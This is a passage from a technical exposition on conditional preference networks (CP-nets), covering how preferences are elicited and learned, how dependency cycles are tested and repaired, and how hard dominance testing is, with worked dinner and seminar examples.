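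For types with more than two values, each test setting needs a ranking instead of a single answer. An interviewer who doesn't rely on the student's account of the dependencies has to ask for a ranking of the dates under each of the three topics and a ranking of the topics under each of the three dates. That takes up to 18 comparisons, about as many as ranking the nine bundles directly. With so few types, it is mainly the student's answer that the date doesn't affect the ranking of topics that reduces the number of comparisons.

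### Lower limits on the number of questions

Two measures from learning theory limit how far any method could improve on these numbers. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of networks is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible pattern of answers fits some network in the class. In the worst case, any method that uses membership and equivalence queries needs at least log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, times that many queries. The teaching dimension is the fewest comparisons, with their answers, needed to distinguish the hardest network in the class from all the others. No method that uses only membership queries can guarantee success with fewer queries than this.

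For ten yes/no variables, the formulas of Alanazi and colleagues give:

| Class of acyclic networks | VC dimension | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| No parents (separable) | 10 | 10 |
| At most one parent each | at least 19 | 20 |
| At most two parents each | at least 35 | 60 to 77 |
| No limit on parents | 1,023 | 5,120 |

The values 35 and 1,023 match the maximum row counts given earlier for such networks. If each swap is drawn as a line between its two bundles, any 1,024 swaps among the 1,024 bundles form a graph with as many lines as nodes, which must contain a loop. One possible pattern of answers makes each bundle on the loop better than the one before it. No consistent network fits that pattern, so the upper limit is 1,023. An earlier lower bound on the VC dimension, by Koriche and Zanuttini, fails when variables have many parents. In this case it gives 2,465, more than twice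 the true value.

With no limit on parents, the hardest network to identify is the one in which no variable has a parent. Any swap the interviewer leaves out could be the one exception to an otherwise fixed ranking, so the interviewer has to check all 5,120. Networks with as many arrows as possible need only 1,023 comparisons. The designer's assumption that each variable has at most one or two parents therefore makes most of the questions unnecessary. If that assumption is false, the method can return a wrong network with no sign of the error.

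### Learning from past choices

An observed choice usually involves bundles that differ in several variables. If the diner chose meat with vegetable soup and red wine over fish with fish soup and white wine, the choice could reflect a preference about the main course, the soup, the wine or some combination. The correct CP-net may also leave the two dinners uncompared. In that case its tables can't explain the choice, and an interviewer who insists that the network account for every choice will end up with an incorrect network.

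Even checking a proposed network against the data is difficult. For a swap, the interviewer only has to look up one row of a table, but other pairs may require a search for a chain of improving flips. Alanazi and colleagues report that deciding whether a network agrees with a set of comparisons is NP-hard, even for acyclic networks with at most two parents per variable and pairs that differ in at most two variables.

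Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) proved the hardness result in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*. Under the usual assumptions about NP-hard problems, the result also rules out efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard form of approximate learning. A PAC learner sees randomly drawn comparisons and must, with high probability, find a network that gets nearly all further comparisons from the same source right. Dimopoulos and colleagues also give an algorithm that does this for a restricted class of comparisons, which they call transparently entailed. The class includes all swaps when the network is acyclic and its tables are complete. According to Koriche and Zanuttini, the algorithm's running time grows as nᵏ for networks with up to k parents per variable. *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability* (Michael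 and Papageorgiou, 2013) is the first experimental study of an algorithm for learning CP-nets.

Simpler networks are easier to learn only in some cases. Koriche and Zanuttini cite a result by Lang and Mengin that a polynomial-time method can fit a separable network to arbitrary comparisons. But corrections alone are not enough to learn even a single chain of dependencies efficiently, if they may involve any pair of bundles. Suppose ten features form a chain in which the agent wants each feature only if the previous one is present. The chain has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a correction may reveal only that five particular features are not the first five, which excludes one order in 252. A learner that can also ask membership queries needs at most n + 1 corrections and 4n + e⌈log₂ n⌉ queries to learn any network with at most one parent per variable. A shop with a long purchase history could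 therefore still gain a lot from asking a few questions.

### Missing and spurious parents

When a parent is missing from the graph, the agent's answers can contradict the table. Suppose the interviewer draws no arrow from topic to date and asks for a single ranking of dates. The student thinks of topic t1 and answers d1 ≻ d2 ≻ d3. Later, when the topic is t3, the student prefers d3 to d1, and no single row can contain both answers. If the interviewer never asks about dates with another topic, the mistake goes undetected.

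A contradiction can also come from a slip or a change of mind. To check, the interviewer can repeat both questions with the same bundles. If the answers stay the same, at least one variable that changed between the two questions is a missing parent, and a binary search will find it. If either answer changes, the student may have made a mistake, or the ranking may depend on something outside the bundle, such as the student's other deadlines that week. If it depends on an outside factor, the designer can add that factor as a variable or ask for separate tables for each situation.

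A parent is spurious if its value never affects the ranking in the child's table. In the student's table, the rows for t1 and t2 agree but the row for t3 differs, so the topic is a real parent of the date. If all three rows had been identical, the designer could have deleted the arrow from topic to date. With several parents, the designer tests each one by comparing rows that differ only in that parent's value, and the parent is spurious only if the rows match in every such comparison. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that removing all the spurious parents from an acyclic network with yes/no variables leads to the same smallest network, whichever version the agent started from.

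Missing parents do more harm than spurious ones because they make the table wrong for some bundles. A spurious parent adds questions for the agent and can create a cycle in the graph that has no basis in the agent's preferences, so it is worth deleting arrows from spurious parents before testing for cycles.

The designer can also merge the rows for t1 and t2 into one line, which shortens the table without changing its meaning. Learning a table in this shortened form can be much harder. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that, if rows may be missing, it is at least as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas written as a list of alternative conditions, a long-standing problem that was still open in 2010.

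### Missing rows and unreliable answers

An agent may be unable to rank a variable's values in some situations. In another of Koriche and Zanuttini's examples, Susan prefers a direct flight at night but has no settled preference by day, because she sometimes likes to stretch her legs at a transit airport. The table for stopovers has a row for night flights and none for day flights. A missing row doesn't make an acyclic network inconsistent, but it leaves more bundles uncompared.

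A missing row differs from a tie, but the literature does not always distinguish them. Alanazi and colleagues describe a film viewer who prefers one actor to another in comedies and considers them equally good in other films. They leave out the row for other films, where Koriche and Zanuttini would record a tie.

Allowing for missing rows roughly doubles the number of questions. If the agent says no to "do you prefer x to x'?", the interviewer must also ask the reverse, since the agent may have no preference. If the agent can answer "neither" to the first question, the second is unnecessary.

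Alanazi and colleagues also analyse agents who answer some comparisons wrongly or with "I don't know", and who would give the same answer if asked again. With ten yes/no variables, each row of the table for a variable with two parents covers 128 swaps. If the agent answers none of those 128, no method can recover the row. If the failures are spread out, the interviewer can ask the same question in the nine settings that differ from the original in one other variable, and take the majority answer. At most two of the nine changes affect a parent, so at least seven of the true answers match the true answer to the original question. The method is certain to work if at most four of the nine go unanswered, or if at most one answer is wrong. To guard against wrong answers, the interviewer must do this for every question, which multiplies the number of questions by about nine.

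The assumption that errors are spread out is strong, because people are likely to make more mistakes on comparisons they find difficult, and those may well be in the same row.

Other methods accept an approximate network. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* (Labernia, Yger and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that searches for parents while allowing for incoherent answers, and tests it on synthetic and real data. Alanazi and colleagues also list methods that use statistical tests or evolutionary search, and one that reconstructs the induced preference graph directly in time exponential in the number of variables.

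Learning numerical weights is another way to handle inconsistent answers. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) scores each solution by a weighted average of several objectives and estimates the weights from pairwise comparisons. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person is more likely to choose the option with the higher score but sometimes chooses the other. One contradictory answer therefore shifts the estimated weights a little instead of making a table inconsistent. The scores also settle the trade-offs between objectives that a CP-net leaves open. However, a fixed weight for each objective cannot express a preference that reverses depending on the value of another variable, such as the student's ranking of dates, unless the designer adds an objective for the combination.

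### Asking only what the decision needs

An allocator may not need the whole network. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how to find a lottery that every member of a group accepts. In expectation, its algorithms learn the exact limits of only the few agents with the most restrictive demands. An allocator using a CP-net can similarly ask for less if it assigns the types in order, parents first. The student ranks the three topics, receives one, and then ranks the dates for that topic alone, which takes two rankings instead of four. If the allocator wants to assign topics and dates together, or might reassign a topic later, the student has to supply the other two rankings.

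## Testing the network for cycles and repairing it

A CP-net involves two graphs, and either can contain a cycle. A cycle in the dependency graph links variables, as when a student's ranking of dates depends on the topic and the ranking of topics depends on the date. A cycle in the induced preference graph is a series of improving flips that leads from a bundle back to itself. Only a cycle among bundles makes the agent's statements contradictory. The designer still tests the dependency graph first, because it is much smaller and, if it has no cycle, the preference graph has none either.

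### Testing the variables

To test the dependency graph, the designer repeatedly removes a variable that has no remaining parents, together with its arrows. If this removes every variable, the graph has no cycle, and the order of removal is a topological sort, with every parent before the variables it affects. For the three-variable dinner, the designer removes the main course, then the soup, then the wine.

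If the procedure stops early, every remaining variable has a parent that also remains. If the designer starts from any of these variables and keeps moving to a remaining parent, they must eventually reach the same variable twice, which reveals a cycle. This step is useful because some of the remaining variables may depend on the cycle without being part of it.

A computer can run the test in time proportional to the number of variables plus the number of arrows. It keeps a count of each variable's remaining parents. When it removes a variable, it subtracts one from the count of each of that variable's children, so it handles each arrow only once.

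By the earlier theorem, every acyclic CP-net is consistent. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by building a linear order that satisfies the network, but a short argument by contradiction also works. Suppose that improving flips lead from a bundle back to itself in an acyclic network. Of the variables that change along the way, take the one that comes first in a topological sort. Its parents come earlier in the sort, so they never change, and a single row of its table governs all its flips. Each flip moves the variable to a value that ranks higher in that row, so it can never return to its original value, and the flips can't lead back to the original bundle.

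The same reasoning narrows the search in a cyclic network. In any cycle of bundles, each variable that changes must have a parent that also changes, so the changing variables include a cycle of the dependency graph. The designer therefore only needs to examine groups of variables that depend on one another, directly or through other variables, and tests each group once for every combination of values of its parents outside the group. Suppose a seminar also needs one of ten rooms, the topic and date depend on each other, and the ranking of rooms depends only on the topic. The designer then checks 100 pairs of topic and date instead of 1,000 bundles.

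### Cyclic networks with two variables

A cycle in the dependency graph does not always make the network inconsistent. Two yes/no variables, each the parent of the other, are enough to show both possibilities:

| | Agent wants A to match B, and B to match A | Agent wants A to match B, but B to differ from A |
|---|---|---|
| A, given b | a ≻ a' | a ≻ a' |
| A, given b' | a' ≻ a | a' ≻ a |
| B, given a | b ≻ b' | b' ≻ b |
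| B, given a' | b' ≻ b | b ≻ b' |
| Result | consistent, with ab and a'b' both undominated | inconsistent |

A bundle is undominated if no improving flip leads away from it. When the agent wants a match in both tables, ab and a'b' are each better than both of the mismatched bundles, and the statements leave the order within each pair open. Four linear orders therefore satisfy the network. When the two tables pull in opposite directions, the comparisons go round in a circle:

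ab ≻ a'b ≻ a'b' ≻ ab' ≻ ab.

Boutilier and colleagues gave both cases in 1999, reversing B's table in the consistent network to get the inconsistent one. Two yes/no variables can depend on each other in four ways, two of which are consistent. In the other consistent case, the agent wants the variables to differ in both tables.

*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives an everyday example of the matching pattern. A diner prefers red wine if the meal is meat and white if it is fish, and prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. No acyclic CP-net produces the same comparisons, because an acyclic network always has exactly one undominated bundle and this diner has two.

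Apt, Rossi and Venable, in *CP-nets and Nash equilibria*, explain the difference between the two cases through game theory. They treat each variable as a player who chooses its value according to the preferences in its table. A bundle is undominated exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If there are two players and both want to match, the game has two equilibria. If one wants to match and the other wants to differ, one of them always wants to switch, so there is no equilibrium.

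The seminar that Mackin and Xia describe is a natural cyclic case, since they allow a student's preferences over topics to depend on the date and vice versa. Suppose the student who wants an early date for an easy topic and a late date for a hard one also prefers an easy topic if the date is early and a hard one if the date is late, because a late date leaves more time to prepare. This is the matching pattern again, and both "easy and early" and "hard and late" are undominated.

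Now suppose the student prefers a hard topic if the date is early, because the audience expects less of the first talks, and an easy topic if the date is late. The preferences over dates are the same as before. Improving flips now lead from "easy and early" to "hard and early", then to "hard and late", "easy and late", and back to "easy and early". Each answer is plausible, but no ranking of the four bundles agrees with all of them.

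### Testing the bundles

If the dependency graph has a cycle, the designer can apply the same removal procedure to the induced preference graph, whose nodes are bundles instead of variables. For ten topics and ten dates, this graph has 100 bundles and 900 arrows. Five variables with ten values each give 100,000 bundles and 2.25 million arrows, which a computer can handle easily. But the number of bundles grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 60 yes/no variables in a single cycle would give about 10^18 bundles.

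Goldsmith and colleagues prove that testing a CP-net for consistency is PSPACE-complete, as it is for CI-nets, so probably no method is fast in every case. The test needs little memory because a program that guesses one improving flip after another only needs to store the starting bundle and the current one. A standard theorem converts this program into an ordinary one that still uses a polynomial amount of memory.

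Goldsmith and colleagues show that testing a CP-net for consistency is PSPACE-hard by translating planning problems into CP-nets. Like an action in a plan, an improving flip is available only under certain conditions and changes the current state. They start with a planning problem in which no series of actions returns to an earlier state, and add one action that leads from the goal back to the start. A cycle now exists exactly when some plan reaches the goal. They then split each action into steps that change one variable at a time, and turn these steps into preference statements. A fast test for consistency would therefore also solve planning problems quickly, and these are known to be PSPACE-complete.

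This result depends on how the agent writes the tables. Goldsmith and colleagues use logical conditions, which can be exponentially shorter than a full list of rows. In the networks they construct, half the variables depend on all the others. If the agent wrote out every row, the tables would be about as large as the induced preference graph, and the removal procedure would be fast relative to the size of the input. The proof therefore doesn't show that the test is hard for full tables in which each variable has only a few parents.

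*CP-nets - Reasoning and Consistency Testing* (Domshlak and Brafman, 2002) identifies one class of cyclic CP-nets that is never consistent and others whose consistency can be tested efficiently.

### Ties in an acyclic network

The theorem about acyclic networks assumes that every row is strict, and it can fail when a row contains a tie. The earlier family, for example, is indifferent between rice and wheat but wants a different beverage with each. Its network is acyclic, since the only arrow runs from food to beverage, yet its statements imply that a meal is better than itself.

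The argument for strict tables fails here because the food can change to a tied value and back without making the meal worse. Each change switches which row of the beverage table applies, so the beverage can improve after the first change and then improve back to its original value after the second.

Boutilier and colleagues think that an agent who gives such answers probably wants the two variables to match and doesn't mind which matching pair it gets. An acyclic network can't express this, because a parent's ranking takes priority over the rankings of the variables it affects. In the two-variable dinner, for example, the diner prefers the better soup with the wrong wine to the worse soup with the right wine.

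Ties are safe if the tied values have the same effect on every other variable. If the agent is indifferent between values x and x' of a variable, then each variable that depends on that variable must have the same row for x as for x', whatever the values of its other parents. Boutilier and colleagues state that an acyclic network that meets this condition is consistent, meaning that some ranking with ties satisfies the network.

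The student in the earlier table ranks the dates the same way for topics t1 and t2, and in reverse for t3. A tie between t1 and t2 is therefore safe, but a tie between t3 and either of the others would cause a contradiction. If the student can't decide between t2 and t3, the designer can keep the network consistent by leaving that comparison out of the table.

### Repairing a cycle

The designer should begin by deleting any spurious arrows. In an example from Apt and colleagues with four yes/no variables, the arrows form a cycle from A to B to C to D and back to A, so the removal procedure can't start. But the agent prefers a to a' whether D has the value d or d', so the arrow from D to A is spurious. Deleting it leaves a chain from A to D, which guarantees that the network is consistent.

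If all the arrows in the cycle are real, the designer can remove the cycle by merging enough of its variables into one. If three variables depend on one another in a circle, merging only two of them leaves a cycle between the merged variable and the third. Merging variables that are not on a common cycle can create a new cycle. For example, if A affects C and C affects B, a merged variable AB would be both a parent and a child of C.

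Merging also forces the agent to resolve any contradiction. A student whose four answers form a cycle can't list the four bundles from best to worst without giving up at least one answer. However, Boutilier and colleagues don't regard merging as a general solution, because it enlarges the tables and some agents may find it more natural to state the cyclic preferences.

The designer can also ask the agent which type matters more. According to Boutilier and colleagues, a cycle implies that all the variables in it are equally important, so if the agent says one type matters more, the designer has reason to recheck one of the arrows. If the student says the topic matters more, the designer can ask for a single ranking of topics and delete the arrow from date to topic.

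This can misrepresent a student whose preferences follow the matching pattern. Suppose the student ranks easy topics above hard ones when asked for a single ranking. Together with the rows for the dates, this gives a linear order, from best to worst: easy and early, easy and late, hard and late, hard and early. The bundle "hard and late" was undominated before and is now third, below "easy and late", which the student had said was worse. The designer should therefore show the student the changed comparison and keep the new network only if the student accepts it.

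A designer can also record the answer about importance without deleting an arrow. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2006) extends CP-nets with statements about which variable matters more. These statements can settle trade-offs that a CP-net leaves open, but they can't repair an inconsistent network, because they only add comparisons between bundles and don't remove any existing cycle.

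### Keeping the cycle

If a cyclic network is consistent, the designer can leave it as it is. Even an inconsistent network may be good enough when the agent needs only one acceptable choice. *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues, 2006) calls a set of preference statements eligible if it leaves at least one bundle undominated. Suppose a student always prefers speaking in person to speaking online. For in-person talks, the student prefers easy topics and early dates unconditionally, and the contradictory answers apply only to online talks. The four online bundles form a cycle, but an in-person talk on an easy topic at an early date is still the best bundle.

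Domshlak and colleagues find the undominated bundles by turning each row into a constraint that the variable must take its best value if its parents have the values in that row. The undominated bundles are exactly those that satisfy every constraint. For the agent who wants A and B to match, the constraints are "if b, then a", "if b', then a'", "if a, then b" and "if a', then b'", and the solutions are ab and a'b'. The constraints for the contradictory network have no solution.

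Deciding whether an undominated bundle exists is NP-complete for general sets of statements. This is thought to be easier than testing for consistency, since a computer can check a proposed bundle quickly. Domshlak and colleagues add that a designer could remove the contradictions by questioning the user further, but that long interactions are undesirable, for example when someone is configuring a product online. They think it is often enough to offer one of the undominated options.

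That advice suits a shop that can supply any product it offers. In an allocation problem, another agent may already have taken the undominated bundle, so the allocator needs to know how the agent ranks the others. If the network is inconsistent, every linear order of the bundles contradicts some of the agent's statements.

A voting rule for group decisions can also work with cyclic networks. Xia, Conitzer and Lang's *Voting on Multiattribute Domains with Cyclic Preferential Dependencies* uses the example of residents voting on whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Each voter may submit a different CP-net, with or without cycles. The rule compares only pairs of options that differ in one variable, for instance by majority vote, and draws an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. It then chooses the overall winners from the resulting graph by a method that works even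 if the graph contains cycles.

### How common cyclic preferences are

Boutilier and colleagues expect most preferences to be acyclic. In 1999 they saw little need for cycles except to express indifference between certain combinations, such as the two matching pairs. In 2004 they added that acyclic networks had worked well in two applications, presenting web pages and medical multimedia documents, and that they had found it difficult to think of reasonable cyclic examples in other domains.

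Goldsmith and colleagues disagree, arguing that acyclic networks can't capture human preferences even in some simple domains, such as choosing wine and food. Boutilier and colleagues cite the web page project as a success for acyclic networks, but they also say cycles may be more natural there, since the best way to present one component can depend on its neighbours and vice versa.

Xia and colleagues counted the linear orders that satisfy some acyclic CP-net. With two yes/no variables, 16 of the 24 orders do. In the other eight, the agent wants the variables to match in both tables, or to differ in both. With p yes/no variables, the share is at most p!/2^(2^(p−2)), which is less than one in 10^70 for ten variables. If cycles are allowed, every linear order satisfies some CP-net, because the designer can make each variable depend on all the others and fill in each table from the order.

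The count shows that acyclicity is a strong restriction in principle, but it weights all possible orders equally. Almost all of them look random, with the ranking of each variable's values changing unpredictably with all the other variables, and few people would have such preferences over ten features. The diner's wish for a match is a better reason to expect cycles in practice, because it is simple, common and impossible to express in an acyclic network without merging the two variables.

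## How much of the order an acyclic CP-net fixes

An acyclic CP-net has at least one linear order that satisfies it, and usually several. One bundle dominates another if all of these orders rank it higher. If neither bundle dominates the other, the pair is open. All the orders agree on the best and worst bundles, but among the bundles in between, anywhere from none to nearly all of the pairs can be open, depending on the CP-net's arrows and tables.

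### Finding the best bundle

To find the best bundle, the designer takes the variables in topological order, parents first, and gives each one its best value given its parents' values. Boutilier and colleagues call this procedure the forward sweep. It uses one row per variable, so its running time grows linearly with the number of variables. For the three-variable dinner, it chooses meat, then fish soup to go with the meat, then white wine to go with the soup.

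The sweep also works when some values are already fixed. The designer keeps those values and chooses the rest in the same way. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the best dinner is fish with vegetable soup and red wine. If the cellar has only red wine, the best dinner is meat with fish soup and red wine. The diner doesn't switch to vegetable soup to suit the wine, because the wine is not a parent of the soup.

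In the medical record described earlier, the first sweep hides the CT image and shows the X-ray with its parts marked out. If a viewer then zooms in on the top right of the CT image, that choice becomes a fixed value, and a new sweep shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the doctor's notes, which the first sweep hid.

To prove that the result is the best bundle, we start from any bundle that has the fixed values and go through the other variables in topological order, changing each one to its best value given the current values of its parents. Every change is an improving flip. A variable's parents come earlier in the order, so they already have their final values when its turn comes, and the value it receives depends only on the fixed values and the tables. Every starting bundle therefore leads to the same final bundle by improving flips, so every order that satisfies the network ranks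 that bundle highest. Since the rows contain no ties, it is the only best bundle.

Choosing the worst value at each step gives the unique worst bundle by the same argument.

The proof still holds if other agents have taken some of the items, as long as the agent can combine the remaining ones freely. It fails if only certain combinations are available. Suppose a restaurant offers two set menus: meat with vegetable soup and white wine (ab'c), and fish with vegetable soup and red wine (a'b'c'). The diner's tables don't determine which is better.

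### Why a parent outweighs its child

The two linear orders given earlier show that, of the 28 pairs of dinners, these two menus are the only pair whose order the CP-net leaves open. To see why, say that a bundle has a fault at a variable if that variable doesn't have its best value given its parents' values. In the two-variable dinner of soup and wine, changing vegetable soup with red wine to fish soup with red wine replaces a fault in the parent, soup, with a fault in the child, wine, and the diner prefers the result. Soup therefore takes priority even though the diner never said that it mattered more. Boutilier and colleagues describe this consequence of the "all else being equal" reading as somewhat surprising.

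Repairing a fault changes which row of each child's preference table applies, so it can create a new fault in each child. Together, the new faults still matter less than the repaired one. In a chain, each variable has at most one child, so an improving flip never increases the number of faults.

This explains why the CP-net leaves the fish menu and the meat menu unordered. The fish menu has one fault, the main course. The meat menu has two, because fish soup is preferred with meat and red wine is preferred with vegetable soup. Improving flips can't lead from the fish menu to the meat menu because the number of faults would rise. They can't lead from the meat menu to the fish menu because the main course has no parents, so no improving flip changes it from meat to fish.

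A parent can outweigh several children if it affects all of them directly. Suppose the diner wants fish soup and white wine with meat, but vegetable soup and red wine with fish. Replacing fish with meat in the best fish dinner is an improving flip, even though the soup and the wine both become the less preferred choice. The result is the worst meat dinner, so every meat dinner is better than every fish dinner.

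### Counting the orders

A separable CP-net, which has no arrows, leaves the most freedom in choosing a linear order. With yes/no variables, one bundle dominates another exactly when it has the preferred value on every variable where the other does, and on at least one more. Dominance is again set inclusion, as it is with in/out variables for an agent who always wants more goods, but here the sets contain the variables that have their preferred values.

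Two variables give two linear extensions, as with the house and the car, and three variables give 48. The best bundle comes first. The next two places go to bundles with a single fault, because a bundle with two faults must come below both of the corresponding single-fault bundles. There are 3×2 = 6 ways to fill these two places. Suppose they go to the bundles with faults at A and at B. The bundle with a fault at C must then come before the two bundles that combine that fault with another, and those two can be in either order. The bundle with faults at both A and B can go in any of four positions among these three. The worst bundle is always last, so there are 6×2×4 = 48 orders.

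The number then grows very quickly. Brouwer and Christensen (2017), in *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions*, list 1,680,384 orders for four variables and 14,807,804,035,657,359,360 for five. For seven, they found about 6.3 × 10^137, a count that took a desktop computer nearly two and a half hours. The top place must go to an element with nothing above it, so their program tries each such element, counts the orders of the rest in the same way, and adds the results. It stores the counts it has already worked out.

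There is probably no fast way to count the linear extensions of a partial order in general. *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) describes this problem as #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding a single linear extension is easy by comparison.

A CP-net with only a few arrows can fix the order of most pairs of bundles. The next table compares networks with three yes/no variables in which changing the value of any one parent reverses the ranking of the child's values.

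| Network | Arrows | Rows | Open pairs, out of 28 | Linear orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependencies | 0 | 3 | 9 | 48 |
| Soup affects wine; main course separate | 1 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Jacket and trousers affect shirt | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Main course affects soup and wine | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Main course affects soup; soup affects wine | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Every possible arrow | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

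Three of these networks have two arrows each, but they leave different numbers of bundle pairs unordered. In the clothing example, neither the jacket nor the trousers is a parent of the other, so the tables don't determine whether a white jacket is worse than white trousers. In the chain, each variable has priority over the next.

Longer chains leave more pairs of bundles unordered, but still far fewer than separable networks do. With four yes/no variables, a chain leaves 10 of the 120 pairs unordered, and a separable network leaves 55.

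The student who ranks three topics and three dates gives a similar result. The student reverses the ranking of dates for the worst topic, t3. The date d3 is the worst with t2 but the best with t3, so even the worst bundle with t2 is better than the best one with t3. Only three of the 36 pairs of bundles are open, all between a bundle with t1 and one with t2, and five linear orders satisfy the network. If the ranking of dates were the same for every topic, 9 pairs would be open and 42 linear orders would satisfy the network.

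### When only one order is possible

A network has a unique linear order exactly when every two neighbouring bundles in that order differ by a single flip. If two neighbours have no arrow between them in the induced preference graph, swapping them gives another order that violates no row. If every two neighbours have an arrow between them, the arrows form a path through every bundle, and no other order can respect them all.

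With yes/no variables, this condition determines almost everything about the tables. Let Z be the last variable in a topological sort, so that no other variable depends on it. Take any linear order of the combinations of the other variables that satisfies their tables, and replace each combination w with two bundles, first w with the preferred value of Z and then w with the other value. The result satisfies the whole network because the other tables don't depend on Z. So if the network has only one order, that order must have this form, and the other variables on their own must also have only one order.

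Let w' be the combination that comes just after w. The last bundle with w has the less preferred value of Z given w, and the next bundle has the preferred value of Z given w'. These two neighbours already differ in another variable, so they must have the same value of Z. The less preferred value given w is therefore the preferred value given w', so the preferred value of Z alternates from each combination to the next.

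Only one of the other variables changes at each step from w to w', and each of them must change at some step because every combination appears. Each of these changes reverses the ranking of Z, so all the other variables are parents of Z. Removing Z and repeating the argument shows that every variable depends on all the variables before it. A unique order therefore needs every possible arrow, and the tables have

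1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 rows.

There are 2^n bundles, so the tables are no longer a compact description.

The arrows alone are not enough. Each ranking must also reverse whenever any single earlier variable changes, since the preferred value has to alternate at every step. The network is then fully determined by the order of the variables and the best bundle. For n variables, that leaves n! × 2^n possibilities. With three variables, acyclic networks therefore single out only 6×8 = 48 of the 40,320 linear orders. (The match with the 48 orders of the separable network is a coincidence.)

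The dinner chain shows where the alternation can fail. From best to worst, the combinations of main course and soup are ab, ab', a'b' and a'b, and the preferred wines are white, red, red and white. The two reds in a row leave the open pair. To remove it, the diner would have to reverse the wine preferences when the main course is fish, choosing white with vegetable soup and red with fish soup. The unique order would then be

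abc ≻ abc' ≻ ab'c' ≻ ab'c ≻ a'b'c ≻ a'b'c' ≻ a'bc' ≻ a'bc.

The seven steps down this list change the wine, the soup, the wine, the main course, the wine, the soup and the wine, and each of the seven rows accounts for exactly one step. Few diners would choose wine this way, and the pattern becomes even less natural with more variables, because a change in any earlier feature must reverse every later preference.

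Variables with more than two values also need every possible arrow for a unique order, by the same argument. The worst value of Z given w must be the best value given w'. With only two types, the tables stay small. A student could fix a complete order of the 100 topic-date bundles with eleven rankings of ten items, if the worst date for each topic were the best date for the next topic in the ranking. With five types of ten items, a unique order needs 11,111 rankings, compared with 41 for a chain.

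### Testing a single pair

An allocator who only needs to know whether bundle o dominates bundle o' can look for a series of improving flips from o' to o. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this method is sound, so any such series establishes dominance. This holds because every order that satisfies the CP-net must respect each flip, and preferences are transitive.

They also prove that the method is complete for acyclic networks, so if no such series exists, o does not dominate o'. To see why, suppose we add an arrow from o to o' in the induced preference graph, as if o' were better. This creates no cycle, because a cycle would need a path from o' back to o, and there isn't one. A topological sort of the enlarged graph therefore gives a linear order that satisfies the network and ranks o' above o.

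A search isn't always needed to rule out dominance. Suppose o and o' agree on every variable that directly or indirectly affects a variable X, but o has the better value of X. Then o' can't dominate o. In any series of improving flips from o to o', the variables that affect X must end where they began. As in the proof that acyclic networks are consistent, this means none of them can change, so X can only improve and can't reach its worse value in o'.

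For the two set menus, this test is enough to show that the fish menu doesn't dominate the meat menu. The meat menu dominates the fish menu only if a sequence of improving flips leads from the fish menu to the meat menu. The only improving flip from the fish menu replaces the fish with meat, which gives meat, vegetable soup and red wine. The next flips can only change the soup to fish soup and then the wine to white. This sequence never reaches the meat menu, so the CP-net doesn't order the two menus.

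### Easy and hard networks

The difficulty of the search depends mainly on the shape of the dependency graph. For yes/no variables, the main results are:

| Dependency graph | Difficulty of testing dominance |
|---|---|
| Tree (at most one parent per variable) | quadratic time, later improved to linear |
| Polytree (no loop, even ignoring the arrows' directions) | polynomial time, for a limited number of parents |
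| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | NP-hard; whether it is in NP was still open in 2018 |
| Any graph, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

For trees, Boutilier and colleagues give a bottom-up algorithm. It repeatedly sets aside every variable that has its target value and no remaining children, then flips one of the others that can improve and has no descendant that can. It never has to undo a choice, because flips in different branches of a tree don't interfere with each other. If variables remain but none can improve, the answer is no.

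The algorithm is fast because no variable needs many flips. In the shortest series, a yes/no variable flips only to let one of its children flip or to reach its final value, so it flips at most once more than all its children together. In a chain of ten variables, the last one flips at most once, the one before it at most twice, and so on, for a total of at most 55 flips. For some queries on chains, the number of flips needed does grow with the square of the number of variables. Alanazi and colleagues report that later work reduced the time for trees to linear, so a computer can answer such a query faster than it could write out the series.

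The tree algorithm can fail on polytrees because the order of the flips matters when a variable has several parents. Suppose the agent with the matching clothes starts with a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the target is a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt. Changing the jacket and then the shirt reaches the target. But if the search changes the trousers to black first, it can never change them back. For polytrees with at most k parents per variable, a more complicated algorithm takes time proportional to 2^(2k) × n^(2k+3), which grows as n^7 when k = 2.

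Networks in the next class in the table can contain loops if the directions of the arrows are ignored, but they have at most one directed path between any two variables. A computer can quickly check a proposed series of flips for these networks, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Boutilier and colleagues proved this even with a limit of six parents per variable, and *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) lowered the limit to three.

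With more paths between variables, the series of flips may be too long to write down in a reasonable time. If every possible arrow is present, the bound on flips doubles with each earlier variable, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Boutilier and colleagues cite a result that some acyclic networks with no limit on parents do need exponentially long series, so it was unclear whether the general acyclic problem is in NP, which would require a short, easily checked proof of every positive answer. Goldsmith and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, but their result allows cyclic dependency graphs, so it doesn't settle the question for acyclic ones.

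In experiments on relatively small yes/no networks, Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (*Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, 2017) found that no series needed more than (n+1)²/4 flips, rounded down, which is 30 for ten variables. A search that stops at this depth would be much quicker, but it could miss some true comparisons, since nobody has proved that the limit holds for all yes/no networks. If some networks need exponentially long series, the limit must fail for large enough ones.

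### Variables with more than two values

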